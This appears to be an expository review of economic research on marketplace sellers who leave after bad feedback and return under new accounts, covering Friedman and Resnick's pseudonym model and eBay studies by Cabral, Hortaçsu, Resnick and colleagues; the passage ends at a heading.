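# Sellers who leave online marketplaces after bad feedback and return under new accounts: the evidence, and what it implies for AI agents

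## Disposable accounts and the reputation of online sellers

Online marketplaces such as eBay, Amazon and Taobao let people buy from sellers they have never met. The buyer usually pays before seeing the goods. Tadelis notes in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* that the two sides may be thousands of miles apart and unable to check each other's identity in person when they agree to a deal. Most marketplaces run a feedback system to make up for this. After a sale the buyer rates it, often with a short comment, and the marketplace shows the accumulated ratings beside the seller's account. Later buyers can read them before deciding whom to buy from and how much to pay.

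Ratings affect two problems that economists distinguish. Adverse selection occurs when bad sellers enter or stay in a market because buyers cannot tell them from good ones. Moral hazard occurs when a seller makes less effort, for example by packing carelessly or shipping something worse than described, because buyers cannot observe effort before they pay. A public record helps with adverse selection by letting buyers sort sellers, and with moral hazard because sellers' carelessness now can reduce their later sales.

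Both effects depend on the record staying with the person who earned it. On most marketplaces the ratings belong to an account, which a seller can drop. A seller exits when their account stops trading or ceases to exist, and re-enters when the same person or firm comes back under a new account. Whitewashing is exit followed by re-entry to shed a bad record. The same problem arises for AI agents, programs that act on behalf of a person or company, wherever they can take on a new identity with almost no effort or expense.

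The theory of the problem comes largely from *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), which was written with early eBay in mind. eBay members cared about their records. One told Friedman and Resnick that, after a mix-up, a seller had sent him a check for more than the price of the item and asked him not to leave a negative comment. eBay let members change their names but carried the old comments over to the new name. Friedman and Resnick doubted that this would keep members tied to their records, since a member could get another email address and register again "with no trace of the earlier comments".

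### When cheating and restarting pays

Suppose a seller can gain an amount *g* by cheating on a sale. Let *V(old)* stand for what the seller can still expect to earn from the present account by staying honest, *V(new)* for what the same seller can expect to earn from a fresh account, and *c* for the cost of opening one. Cheating and restarting pays when

*g* > *V(old)* − *V(new)* + *c*.

Suppose a seller expects another $500 of profit from an established account, or $420 from a new one that would cost $10 to open. If restarting were impossible, only a fraud worth more than $500 would tempt this seller. If restarting is possible, any fraud worth more than $90 would. If newcomers did as well as established sellers and registration were free, the threshold would be zero, and every profitable fraud would be worth committing, however many buyers complained afterwards.

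The formula also implies that complaints can lower an account's worth only to *V(new)* − *c*, because below that point the owner does better to abandon it. This limit is the same for a seller who cheated and for an honest one who had a run of lost parcels, so even a seller who never stood to gain from cheating can benefit from whitewashing.

A marketplace can act on any term of the inequality. Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive, reduces *g*, although Friedman and Resnick note that escrow services carry significant transaction costs. Charging for accounts or checking who opens them raises *c*. Buyers can widen the gap between *V(old)* and *V(new)* without the operator's help by distrusting sellers who have no record.

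### A market in which newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick model the market as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating although both do better if neither cheats. In every round a large population pairs off at random. Each player's points depend on both choices:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
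| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

Cheating brings one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does, so two strangers who meet only once will both cheat and get nothing. After each round a fraction α of the players leaves for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of new players arrives. A player therefore continues to the next round with probability 1 − α and stays for 1/α rounds on average. Everyone sees the full history of every identifier.

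If players cannot change identifiers, a mild rule keeps everyone honest. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and cheat anyone who broke it. A cheater gains 1 now, but in the next round the partner retaliates and the cheater gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Honesty is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another round exceeds one half. This threshold is low largely because players share a history of one another's behavior. Loiseau (2016), in the lecture slides *Network Economics*, uses the same payoffs but lets players remember only their own past dealings. In a market of a hundred traders, cooperation is then sure to hold only once the chance of another round reaches 0.995, because a cheater seldom meets the same victim again.

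This rule fails when identifiers are free, because a player can cheat, register again, and meet a partner who follows the rule and cooperates with newcomers. Harsher conventions can restore cooperation in theory. If everyone cheats forever after anyone's first offense, nobody has reason to offend. But a single mistake or one malicious player then ruins the market permanently, and Friedman and Resnick calculate that under any fixed error rate the long-run average payoff falls to zero. Limiting the collective punishment to a few rounds does not solve the problem, since in a large population somebody errs in almost every round.

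They call the convention that survives errors "paying your dues". Two established players cooperate with each other, and so do two newcomers. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player cheats. A cheat who returns under a new identifier gains an extra 1 in the round of the fraud but gets −1 instead of 1 in the next round if they meet an established player. The loss is again 2, so honesty is again the better strategy if the chance of continuing exceeds one half. In terms of the earlier inequality, *g* is 1, *c* is zero, and the dues make up the whole difference between *V(old)* and *V(new)*.

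Their exact condition is a little stricter. A returning cheat sometimes meets another newcomer, and then loses only the 1 point that an established player would have extracted from that newcomer. The expected loss is therefore 2 − α, and dues collected in every round deter cheating only if a player's chance of continuing is at least about 0.62. If the chance is higher, dues are needed only some of the time. In Friedman and Resnick's model, established players collect them only in rounds picked by a public random signal. In a large market with few errors, the lowest frequency that still deters cheating is 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)). When a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1), that is about 58 percent of rounds.

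Both genuine newcomers and returning cheats bear the dues, since nobody can tell the two apart. Ignoring small terms for errors, the average payoff per round drops from 1 under full cooperation to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. The loss is about 5 percent when a tenth of the players leave each round, about 14 percent when a quarter leave, and about half a percent when one in a hundred leave.

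Friedman and Resnick's main theorem is that no other equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, does significantly better than dues. If α is below 0.3, then for any average payoff higher than the one under dues, no equilibrium reaches it once errors are rare enough and the population is large relative to the error rate. By the earlier inequality, established players must on average do better than newcomers by enough to make restarting unattractive. Letting established players cheat newcomers creates that gap with the least loss of total payoff. The established player's payoff rises from 1 to 2 and the newcomer's falls from 1 to −1, so the gap grows by three points while their combined payoff falls by one. Schemes in which newcomers begin with small trades and work upward reduce newcomers' payoffs without raising those of established players, so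 they lose more total payoff for the same deterrence.

The theorem also covers rules that punish newcomers only after a round with many offenses. In a large population where a few mistakes are always occurring, one player's fraud hardly changes the total number of offenses, so a punishment that depends on that total deters almost nobody.

The model leaves out prices and other things that matter in a real marketplace. It assumes that the public history is complete and true, but Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge members to leave negative comments, apparently because members feared getting one in return. The model's players also don't know when they will leave, but a real seller who has already decided to quit has no future earnings to protect, so neither dues nor ratings restrain the last few sales.

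Still, behavior resembling dues is easy to find. Friedman and Resnick describe people trading cards for the game *Magic* online, where the trader without a reputation has to mail a card first and hope that the other reciprocates. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's check to clear before shipping, and a new seller might have to accept a lower price. The lower price, lower sales or worse treatment that an account without a record receives is a newcomer penalty, which several researchers have measured on eBay and Taobao.

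### Two remedies and who pays for them

Friedman and Resnick propose charging for identifiers, which replaces informal dues with an explicit fee, *c*. In the simplest version, the operator divides the fees among everyone who played in the previous round. Nobody loses on average, and players who keep buying new identifiers subsidize the rest. But the payout gives people a reason to stay after they have lost interest, and anyone who expects to stay only briefly will not earn the fee back. If the operator keeps the money or gives it to charity, both problems disappear, but a different one arises.

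An entry fee hurts some players more than others. Friedman and Resnick consider a market in which a unit of money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones, and each player has a 0.1 chance (α) of leaving after each round. A wealthy player gains 1 point by cheating and, nine times in ten, stays and has to pay the fee again, but loses only a hundredth of a point for each unit paid. To deter that player, the fee has to be roughly 111 units. A poor player loses a full point for each unit and can expect to earn at most 10 points over a whole stay, so will never join. Paid entry therefore burdens poor players and people who are only trying the market out, and a fee low enough to admit them leaves the wealthiest free to cheat. Honest players would get a forfeitable bond back, but someone would have to judge who has misbehaved, and Friedman and Resnick thought Internet users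 would distrust any such authority.

They prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and certifies only one pseudonym for that person in each market or forum. Cryptography can keep the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it has certified. They explain the method, known as a blind signature, by analogy. The applicant seals a letter naming the new pseudonym in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the signature, confirms that this person has not applied before, and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. The applicant then takes out the letter and can show it to anyone. Other players cooperate with certified identifiers and cheat uncertified ones, so everybody chooses to get certified. The earlier mild rule then sustains nearly full cooperation without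 any dues, even when players differ in wealth.

The scheme puts almost no burden on an honest person who wants a single account, but it has other drawbacks. Somebody has to run and audit an intermediary that is by design a monopolist. People who cannot or will not prove who they are meet with general distrust, since refusing marks them as untrustworthy. Users also lose more privacy as the identifier covers more sites. A certificate valid for every auction site would make a fraud on one visible on all, but it would also link a person's sale of sex toys to the same person's sale of children's toys. Finally, the scheme depends on how good the identity check is, because a determined cheat can borrow other people's names.

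### Turnover and the price of distrust

Peer-to-peer networks, where users download files from one another's computers instead of a central server, face the same problem. Many users take files and offer none. Feldman and Chuang's 2005 survey, *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, cites measurements of the Gnutella network in which about 70 percent of users shared nothing in 2000 and 85 percent by 2005. A network can give such users slower service, but they can come back under another name.

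*Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) models a network whose users differ in generosity. Each user shares or free-rides depending on how their generosity compares with the current burden of contributing, which falls as more people contribute. If average generosity is too low, the system collapses, but the network can prevent this by giving free-riders worse service. When the model also includes arrivals, departures and whitewashers, who leave and rejoin under new identities, the network has to impose this penalty on every newcomer. In the model, this harms performance significantly only when turnover among users is high.

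Friedman and Resnick's formula, though derived from a quite different game, supports the same conclusion, since α/(2 − α) stays small as long as few players come and go. Distrust of strangers does little harm in a settled community, but it does much more where a large share of the members at any time are honest newcomers, as in a marketplace full of occasional sellers clearing out their attics. Feldman and Chuang describe a policy that could reduce this harm by adjusting to how recent strangers have behaved, so that the network punishes newcomers less when few of them turn out to be cheats. Such adjustments bring only slight gains among the calculating players of Friedman and Resnick's game.

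### Lost sales, exits and returns

All of this describes what a rational seller would do. To find out what sellers actually do, researchers can look for falls in sales, exits and re-entries.

A fall in sales or prices after bad feedback is the easiest evidence to obtain, because ratings and often prices are public. It indicates that buyers read a seller's record and act on it, so an account can lose value. It does not show whether the owner has another account.

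An exit is harder to establish because sellers rarely announce that they have closed an account. Researchers have to adopt a working rule, such as counting a seller as gone if the account has no listings after a certain date. People also stop selling because they have run out of stock or found a job, so it is useful to compare the exit rates of sellers with good and bad records, or the ratings sellers received just before leaving with their earlier ones. Even a cluster of complaints just before an exit is ambiguous, because bad ratings may have driven the seller out, or the seller may have already decided to leave and taken less care over the last orders.

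To observe a re-entry, a researcher has to link two accounts, and whitewashers try to leave nothing that links them. Feldman and Chuang describe whitewashers as indistinguishable from legitimate newcomers. A marketplace's operator may hold bank details or addresses that would link the accounts, but these don't appear on the public pages from which most outsiders collect their data, and a careful seller will register with a relative's details. Any count of detected returns is therefore a minimum and overrepresents careless sellers.

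A low count of returning sellers is also hard to interpret. If the penalty on newcomers is large enough, the dues-paying equilibrium predicts few deliberate frauds and few returns under new accounts. But a low count could also mean that the penalty is too small and many sellers return undetected. The size of the penalty therefore matters a great deal to the argument.

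## eBay, 2002 to 2004: sellers who left after bad ratings

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, measured exits and falls in sales among 819 eBay sellers, using only eBay's public pages. Two drafts under the same title, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2004) and Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006), describe the data and regressions at length. The estimates changed slightly between versions. For example, a seller's weekly sales growth falls from +7 to −7 percent after the first bad rating in the 2006 draft, and from +5 to −8 percent in the published article.

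### Ratings as a record of sales

The economists Luís Cabral of New York University and Ali Hortaçsu of the University of Chicago collected eBay pages every month between October 24, 2002 and March 16, 2003. They chose four goods that differ little from one seller to the next: a 2002 five-dollar gold coin (about $50), a 2001 set of silver proof coins ($78), an IBM Thinkpad T23 laptop ($580) and a 1998 Holiday Teddy Beanie Baby, a collectible soft toy ($11). According to the FBI's Internet fraud unit, laptops drew the most fraud complaints of any good in online auctions, followed by Beanie Babies.

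eBay kept every rating a seller had ever received on view but removed prices and item descriptions after 30 days. Cabral and Hortaçsu could therefore read a seller's whole history of ratings, but could not see what the seller had charged before the study began, or even what the seller had sold. They used the number of ratings per week as a stand-in for the number of sales.

Using ratings in place of sales works only if buyers rate a steady share of their purchases. Cabral and Hortaçsu matched the sales they had observed with the ratings and found that buyers had rated 40.7 percent of them. Coin buyers left ratings more often than buyers of laptops and toys, but the chance of a rating did not depend reliably on the seller's size or share of bad ratings. If satisfied buyers became less willing to leave praise once a seller had a complaint, sales would seem to fall even if they had not. Cabral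 and Hortaçsu think it more likely that these buyers become more willing.

Buyers could grade a sale as positive, neutral or negative. Cabral and Hortaçsu counted neutrals as negatives because they concluded from eBay's discussion boards that members saw a neutral grade as much closer to a complaint than to praise. Neutral and negative grades were both rare. Excluding neutrals, the median seller had 397 positive ratings and one negative, and more than a quarter of the sellers had no negatives.

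### Sales after the first negative

For each seller, Cabral and Hortaçsu compared average weekly sales growth in the four weeks before and the four weeks after the first negative rating. In the published article, growth falls from about +5 percent a week to about −8 percent. A seller who starts with 100 sales a week would reach about 122 after four weeks at the first rate and fall to about 73 at the second, which is about 40 percent lower.

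The 2006 draft's headline figures are those for laptop sellers, and Cabral and Hortaçsu found falls of similar size for the other three goods. In that draft, average weekly growth in percent was as follows:

| | Laptop | Silver proof set | Gold coin | Beanie Baby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first negative | +7.1 | +6.9 | +9.0 | +14.2 |
| After the first negative | −6.8 | −7.5 | −3.9 | −4.3 |
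| Before the second negative | +4.0 | +4.5 | −0.2 | +7.7 |
| After the second negative | +9.9 | +8.0 | +9.5 | +8.0 |

The fall in sales growth after the first negative is statistically significant for all four goods. Growth did not fall after the second negative for any of them, and the changes after the third went in both directions and were too small to distinguish from chance. The table also shows that sales of three of the four goods were growing again by the weeks before the second negative.

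A seller who is losing interest may ship late and list fewer items, so sales can fall after a bad rating without the rating being the cause. Cabral and Hortaçsu therefore looked at negative ratings that buyers had left by mistake while writing praise, such as "Excellent person to work with and I would highly recommend!" Poor service cannot have caused these ratings, but they still count against the seller. Across 41 first negatives left by mistake, sales growth fell from +13.9 percent a week before the rating to −11.9 percent after it. That fall of 25.7 points has a standard error of 7.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that mistakes did more harm than real complaints. Growth did not fall after the 19 second negatives left by mistake.

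The pattern could also arise without anyone reacting to the rating. Every sale carries some risk of a complaint, so a first complaint is more likely to come in an unusually busy week, and quieter weeks tend to follow. The test with mistaken ratings has the same problem, since buyers can only make such a mistake after a sale. But second and third negatives should also tend to come in busy weeks, and sales did not drop reliably after those, which suggests that the first negative had a real effect. The sample also leaves out sellers who quit soon after their first negative and before October 2002. Cabral and Hortaçsu point out that this probably makes the measured effect too small.

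Sales can fall because buyers bid less or because a discouraged seller lists fewer items, and a count of ratings does not show which happened. Prices offer some evidence about buyers. When Cabral and Hortaçsu compared different sellers of the same good, those with a larger share of negatives seemed to get lower prices, but the relationship disappeared once they allowed for one dealer with close to half of the laptop market. A change in eBay's layout gave them a better test. Until March 1, 2003, eBay showed only a seller's net score beside the name, and buyers had to open another page to work out the share of negatives. From then on, eBay displayed the percentage of positives. An extra percentage point of negatives had no reliable relationship with price before the change, and afterwards its estimated effect on price was about 16 percentage points more negative. Buyers apparently used the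 figure when they no longer had to calculate it. But the estimate has a standard error of about 8 points and relies on roughly two weeks of auctions after the change.

### The second negative came sooner

In the published article, negative ratings after the first arrive 25 percent faster than the first. In the 2006 draft, Cabral and Hortaçsu measured this by counting ratings from sales instead of days, so that busier sellers would not seem worse. For 311 sellers with several negatives, the first came after 241 ratings on average and the second after another 189. Laptop sellers had 93 ratings before the first negative and 59 between the first and the second.

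Comparing only surviving sellers with at least two negatives could make the first negative seem to take longer to arrive than the second. The comparison leaves out sellers who quit after an early complaint, which makes the wait for the first negative look longer, and sellers still waiting for their second. Cabral and Hortaçsu therefore repeated the count for 28 sellers who had joined after data collection began, including eight with only one negative so far. The first negative came after 257 ratings on average and the second after another 174, but the sample is small and the calculation uses a rule of thumb for the eight.

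The change might also lie with buyers, who may find it easier to complain about a seller who already has a complaint. Cabral and Hortaçsu tested several versions of this idea:

- Sellers could punish a complaint by leaving a negative for the buyer, a practice possible until eBay's 2008 rule change. They did so after about 40 percent of negatives and 10 percent of neutrals. But they were no more likely to retaliate against the first complaint than against later ones, so buyers had no special reason to hold back the first.
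- Buyers who left first negatives were not habitually harsher, judging by the ratings they had given other sellers.
- A student who read pairs of first and second complaints, without knowing which was which, judged the second one nastier in 51 percent of cases.
- If buyers were simply following one another, vague grievances should have become more common among second complaints. The mix of reasons barely changed, and the share complaining that the item never arrived rose from 10 to 13 percent.

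Cabral and Hortaçsu conclude that the sellers changed their behavior. In their model, good sellers nearly always satisfy the buyer, while bad sellers do so with probability α if they make an effort and a lower probability β if they don't. A bad seller with a spotless record makes an effort because buyers who see only praise are likely to mistake them for a good seller. After the first negative reveals that the seller is bad, buyers expect poor service and effort is no longer worthwhile. The argument requires moderately patient sellers, since very impatient ones never make an effort and very patient ones could adopt almost any pattern of behavior.

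A seller's first negative rating also lowers *V(old)*, the value of the established account, so a smaller fraud is enough to make cheating and restarting profitable. If the rating cut that value from $500 to $450 in the earlier example, the smallest profitable fraud would drop from $90 to $40.

The model explains the direction of these changes better than their size. In the 2004 draft, Cabral and Hortaçsu estimate from the spacing of complaints that a good seller satisfies a buyer with a probability (α) of about 0.997, and a bad seller with a probability (β) of about 0.994. Buyers in the model pay according to their chance of a good transaction, so learning that a seller is bad should lower their bids by at most 0.6 percent. That seems too little to account for a 40 percent loss of sales in a month. Perhaps buyers dread a bad transaction far more than the model assumes, or overreact to a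 first complaint. A tiny difference may also be enough to send them elsewhere when other sellers are offering the same coin or laptop.

### Who had gone by January 2004

In the first week of January 2004, Cabral and Hortaçsu checked the 819 accounts again. Of these, 152 had made no transactions in the previous 45 days, which included the Christmas season, when eBay was busiest. For another 104, eBay reported that the account name was no longer valid. The 2006 draft counts both groups as exits, for a total of 256 accounts, or 31 percent of the sample. A summary the two wrote for general readers at NYU Stern mentions another 61 sellers who had bought something in those 45 days but sold nothing. The 2004 draft counted them as exits in its main analysis, but the 2006 draft does not.

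Cabral and Hortaçsu then tested whether a seller's record in May 2003 predicted exit by January 2004. They used a logit regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome while the other factors are held fixed. The factors were the logarithms of a seller's numbers of positive and negative ratings. These logarithms appear to be base 10, since the 2004 draft describes one unit as a tenfold increase and the scale on the 2006 graph ends at 5, just above the base-10 logarithm of 52,298, the largest seller's number of ratings.

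The number of positive ratings was a strong predictor of exit. Its coefficient in the 2006 draft is −0.58 (standard error 0.11), so having ten times as many positives cuts the predicted odds of exit by a little under half. For a seller with an average number of negatives, the predicted chance of exit falls from about 60 percent with 10 positives to about 20 percent with 10,000. The coefficient implies a chance of about 46 percent with 100 positives and 32 percent with 1,000.

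The number of negatives was a weaker predictor. Its coefficient for all exits is 0.34, with a standard error of 0.22, which is not statistically significant. For a seller with ten times as many negatives, the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of exit to doubled odds. Cabral and Hortaçsu's sample is too small to settle whether sellers with more negatives were more likely to leave.

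An invalid account name may mean that eBay suspended the seller or that the seller renamed the account, so Cabral and Hortaçsu had reason to test other definitions of exit. In their 2004 draft, they reran the regression with the invalid names counted as still present, then with the 61 buyers counted as present, and finally with both. They used a probit regression, which is similar to a logit, and reported changes in probability. A tenfold increase in negatives went with a chance of exit that was 9 percentage points higher under the strictest definition (standard error 3.9) and 6.6 points higher under the broadest (standard error 4.9). Only the first of these estimates is statistically significant, but they are close enough that the choice of definition may matter less than the difference in significance suggests. The result for positives was strong under every definition.

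Cabral and Hortaçsu regard the result for positives as support for their theory that sellers with better reputations have less reason to leave. But the number of positives also reflects how long and how actively someone has been selling. A seller with 10 positives may have been clearing out a cupboard, and would be more likely to stop than a seller with 10,000, who is probably running a business, even if nobody read the ratings. The regression has no separate measure of how long sellers had been active or how committed they were, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. The number of negatives is a more direct test of whether bad feedback drives people out, and the evidence there is much weaker.

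### The last 25 ratings

Complaints clustered at the end of an account's life would be more specific evidence. Cabral and Hortaçsu examined the last 25 ratings from sales of the accounts that had stopped trading. They left out the 104 invalid names, whose ratings were no longer available, and sellers who had carried on as buyers. On average, 4.38 percent of the last 25 ratings were negative, compared with 1.61 percent over the accounts' lifetimes. The difference is significant at the 1 percent level, but it is modest in number of ratings. The average account received about 1.1 negatives in its last 25 ratings, and its lifetime rate would have produced 0.4.

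Some accounts ended much worse than this. One seller with 22,755 positive ratings received 11 negatives in its last 25 ratings, after only 54 in all the earlier ones. If the average covers the 152 accounts that had made no recent transactions, this seller alone adds about 0.3 percentage points to the 4.38 percent average. A few similar cases could produce much of the overall difference, and the average does not show how common they were.

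To examine such cases separately, Cabral and Hortaçsu called an exit opportunistic if the seller's share of negatives in the last 25 ratings was more than twice the lifetime share. They reran the 2006 regression for these exits only, again without the invalid names, which left 715 accounts. The number of negatives in May 2003 now had a statistically significant coefficient of 1.02 (standard error 0.40). Having ten times as many negatives was associated with nearly three times the odds of an opportunistic exit. On their graph, the predicted chance is about 10 percentage points higher at 100 negatives than at 10. The number of positives, which had predicted exits in general, was no longer significant (−0.33, standard error 0.22).

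This regression seems to connect a bad record with leaving, which the first did not, but the definition of an opportunistic exit makes it hard to interpret. One negative in 25 ratings is 4 percent, so a single complaint is enough to qualify any seller whose lifetime share is below 2 percent. A seller with a constant 1.61 percent risk of a complaint per rating would receive at least one in the last 25 about a third of the time by luck. A seller who never received a negative can't qualify. Some complaints may also count in both the predictor and the outcome. If an account went quiet around May 2003, its last 25 ratings were part of the record that Cabral and Hortaçsu used to predict how it would end. The simple comparison of 4.38 with 1.61 percent avoids most of these problems and is better evidence that service or luck got worse toward the end.

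A seller's feedback getting worse before they leave does not show what they intended. In the 2006 draft, Cabral and Hortaçsu suggest two explanations. Sellers may build up a good record and then, planning to leave, take buyers' money without delivering what they promised. Or something outside their control may go wrong and bring a run of complaints, after which they give up. As an example of an outside change, they describe a seller who moves farther from a shipping depot, which they use to explain why complaints multiply after the first. They say that anecdotes favor deliberate cheating in many cases but that more research is needed. Sellers who were careless with their last few orders, without planning to defraud anyone, could leave the same record.

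These explanations imply different patterns in the weeks before an exit. A seller planning a final fraud would want as many orders as possible, so sales should hold up or rise until the end, and most of the complaints should be about goods that never arrived. If complaints drove the seller out, sales should fall before the exit, as they do after a first negative rating. Cabral and Hortaçsu sorted first and second complaints by type but not those in the last 25 ratings, and they do not report how quickly leavers were selling at the end.

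### Staying, leaving and coming back

In the 2004 draft, Cabral and Hortaçsu model exit as secretly changing identity and starting a new history. Each seller faces a cost of changing identity that varies randomly each period. A new account is worth the same whatever the seller's old record, so sellers with worse records gain more by switching. The model therefore predicts that sellers with more negatives and fewer positives will be more likely to exit and re-enter. But Cabral and Hortaçsu could observe only that an account had gone quiet or a name had become invalid. They did not try to link these accounts to new ones, so their data do not show how many of the 256 owners came back, if any.

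The sample also misses the people most likely to return under new accounts. It includes only sellers who offered one of the four goods during the collection period, and the typical one had hundreds of ratings. Someone who opened an account, cheated a few buyers and dropped it within a month had little chance of appearing, and anyone who left before October 2002 had none. Sellers who changed accounts during the study could appear twice, as two unrelated people. The exit rate of 31 percent therefore describes mostly established sellers, who had the most to lose by starting again.

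The histories show that many sellers stayed after a first complaint, since all 311 in the comparison of first and second negatives kept selling under the same name. In the 2006 draft, Cabral and Hortaçsu argue that if reputation worked only by buyers withdrawing their trust after a bad sale, and if changing names meant losing almost nothing, sellers should leave after the first negative and start again under another name. They conclude that sellers must have lost something significant by restarting, and they consider possible sources of that loss.

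Sellers could advertise to establish a new name, but advertising was not important on eBay. They might have to start with few sales and build up gradually. That fits the growth in sales before a seller's first negative rating, but buyers would have to coordinate closely to hold every newcomer back. Or sellers might have to begin as buyers, since eBay members could earn ratings for buying as well as selling. Among the sampled sellers, the share who had mostly bought in their first 20 rated transactions and mostly sold in their last 20 ranged from 22 percent for laptops to 38 percent for Beanie Babies. New sellers would then have to spend time and money buying a few cheap items, and pay for them promptly, before their accounts looked respectable.

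Such dues would deter only sellers who found them expensive. Cabral and Hortaçsu cite anecdotal evidence that members earned good ratings more easily as buyers than as sellers, and did not check whether the ratings in a record came from buying or selling. If so, a seller with a ruined account could open a new one and build a decent record on it by buying things for a modest sum. There is little sign in the records that this was the main reason for buying first. In both drafts, sellers who had started as buyers tended to have fewer negatives, and in the 2004 draft they were neither more nor less likely to exit. Many may have been collectors who found they could make money by selling.

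Lower prices for newcomers are the remaining candidate. Cabral and Hortaçsu had no prices from their sellers' early careers, but they cite a field experiment in which an unknown account got lower prices than an established one. They note that buyers set the price in an auction and would have no reason to bid less for the same item unless they expected worse service. In their model, buyers have reason to expect it because some accounts without a record belong to bad sellers who have abandoned an old account.

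## What starting again costs a seller on eBay and Taobao

If buyers bid less for goods from an account without a record, a seller who restarts loses money even when the goods and service stay the same. This loss is hard to measure from ordinary sales data because established sellers also tend to write better listings, answer questions faster and perhaps stock better goods. A comparison of old and new accounts therefore mixes the value of the record, which a seller loses by restarting, with the value of experience, which the seller keeps. The best test would have the same person sell the same goods under an old account and a new one.

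### Two hundred pairs of postcard lots

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports this test. One of the four researchers, John Swanson, was a dealer in vintage postcards whose eBay account had a net score (positive ratings minus negative ones) above 2,000 and a single negative. He opened seven new accounts and sold postcards under all eight names for about three months.

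Swanson put together 200 pairs of lots, matched by subject and value. A typical lot was 36 old Valentine cards. For each pair, he chose at random which lot to sell under his established name and which under a new one, and he listed the two in different weeks so that buyers would not see them side by side. Each account had its own email address and page layout, but the descriptions, payment terms and service were the same. The two lots in a pair were meant to have the same minimum bid, between $4.99 and $49.99, but Swanson accidentally set unequal ones for two pairs, which left 198 for analysis.

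The established account sold 63 percent of its lots and the new accounts 56 percent. In 59 pairs the results were tied, usually because neither lot sold. Of the remaining pairs, the established account did better in 81 and the new accounts in 58.

To estimate the price difference, Resnick and colleagues had to account for unsold lots. When nobody bids, the most anyone would have paid is below the minimum bid by an unknown amount. They used a censored regression, which treats the minimum bid as an upper limit on the price instead of discarding the lot. They estimated that buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more to the established account, or $1.23 on the median sale of $14.99. A 2003 draft by Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, under the same title, gave 7.6 percent.

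The estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 percent in favor of the new accounts to about 19 percent in favor of the old one, and the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that a good record can't lower the price. The estimate also depends on how one treats lots that sold at exactly the minimum bid. The price in an eBay auction reflects what the second-highest bidder would pay, so if a lot has only one bidder, its price is just an upper limit on what a second would have paid. When Resnick and colleagues also treated these prices as upper limits, the estimated difference rose to between 19 and 20 percent.

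They also worried about repeat customers. Counting bidders once for each lot they bid on, 24 percent of those on the established account's lots had rated Swanson before the experiment, compared with 11 percent on the new accounts' lots. Some or all of the premium may therefore have come from people who knew him rather than strangers reading his score. This matters for judging eBay's rating system, but less for estimating the cost of a restart, which includes losing the customers who look for the old account's name.

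The comparison also differs from a real restart because Swanson's old account was nearly spotless, while a seller who restarts to shed a bad record gives up an account that buyers already distrust. The 8.1 percent is therefore closer to what a seller with an excellent record would lose by cheating, getting caught and starting over than to what a seller with a poor record would lose by switching accounts.

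### A bad rating on a new account

In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues tested what happens when a new account gets complaints. Using invented names, they bought lots from three of Swanson's new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, claiming that the goods were not as described or in worse condition. They then matched these accounts with new ones that had similar numbers of positives and no negatives. For example, they paired an account that had 12 positives and one negative with an account that had 17 positives. Swanson sold another 35 pairs of lots over three weeks.

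The accounts without complaints sold 16 of their 35 lots (46 percent), and those with complaints sold 14 (40 percent). Where the results of a pair differed, the account with complaints did better slightly more often, 11 times to 9. With so few pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the results did not consistently favor the accounts without complaints.

Buyers had reason to care about past complaints. Resnick and colleagues looked at eBay transactions from one day in February 1999 by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings. Sellers without a previous neutral or negative rating received one after 0.7 percent of these sales, and sellers with exactly one received another after 2.5 percent. The most likely reason that buyers ignored the complaints is that they did not see them. eBay did not yet display the percentage of positives, and a complaint lowers a net score of 12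 only to 11. The negatives were also terse and came from accounts with no ratings of their own. The two on one account appeared within a minute of each other, a mistake that Resnick and colleagues regret. In a University of Michigan press release, *Established eBay sellers get higher prices for good reputations* (2006), Resnick suggested that buyers were wary of all new sellers, with or without complaints.

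A new seller in this position has little reason to restart, since a blank account would sell no better than one with a complaint. But the same result removes much of the reason to behave well. Because the seller's present account is worth hardly more than a fresh one, the threshold in the inequality for cheating and restarting falls to little more than the cost of registering. The seller may not need to restart, because buyers who overlook the complaint will keep buying from the old account. Resnick and colleagues concluded that new sellers should have been able to profit by cheating.

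This probably changed with the new display of March 2003, which seems to have made buyers pay attention to negatives. An account with 12 positives and one negative would show about 92 percent, far below the usual figure, while a seller with thousands of positives could receive a complaint with no visible change. Beginners with an early complaint would therefore gain the most from a blank account, and they would also lose the least by giving up their old one.

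An early complaint can also make later buyers more likely to complain, especially when the seller has a short record. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, used eBay's internal records to study negative ratings that buyers had left by mistake and later withdrew. They examined sales made before the mistaken rating appeared but rated afterwards, so the seller could not have changed the service in response. Buyers were about one percentage point more likely to rate these sales negatively, a large increase where only 2.6 percent of ratings were neutral or negative. The increase was about four points for sellers with no more than 73 positive ratings and about half a point for those with more. This evidence suggests that buyers also contribute to the faster arrival of later complaints, which Cabral and Hortaçsu had attributed to sellers' own behavior. A beginner who opens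 a new account avoids the further complaints that the first one would have attracted.

### How long buyers take to recognize a good seller

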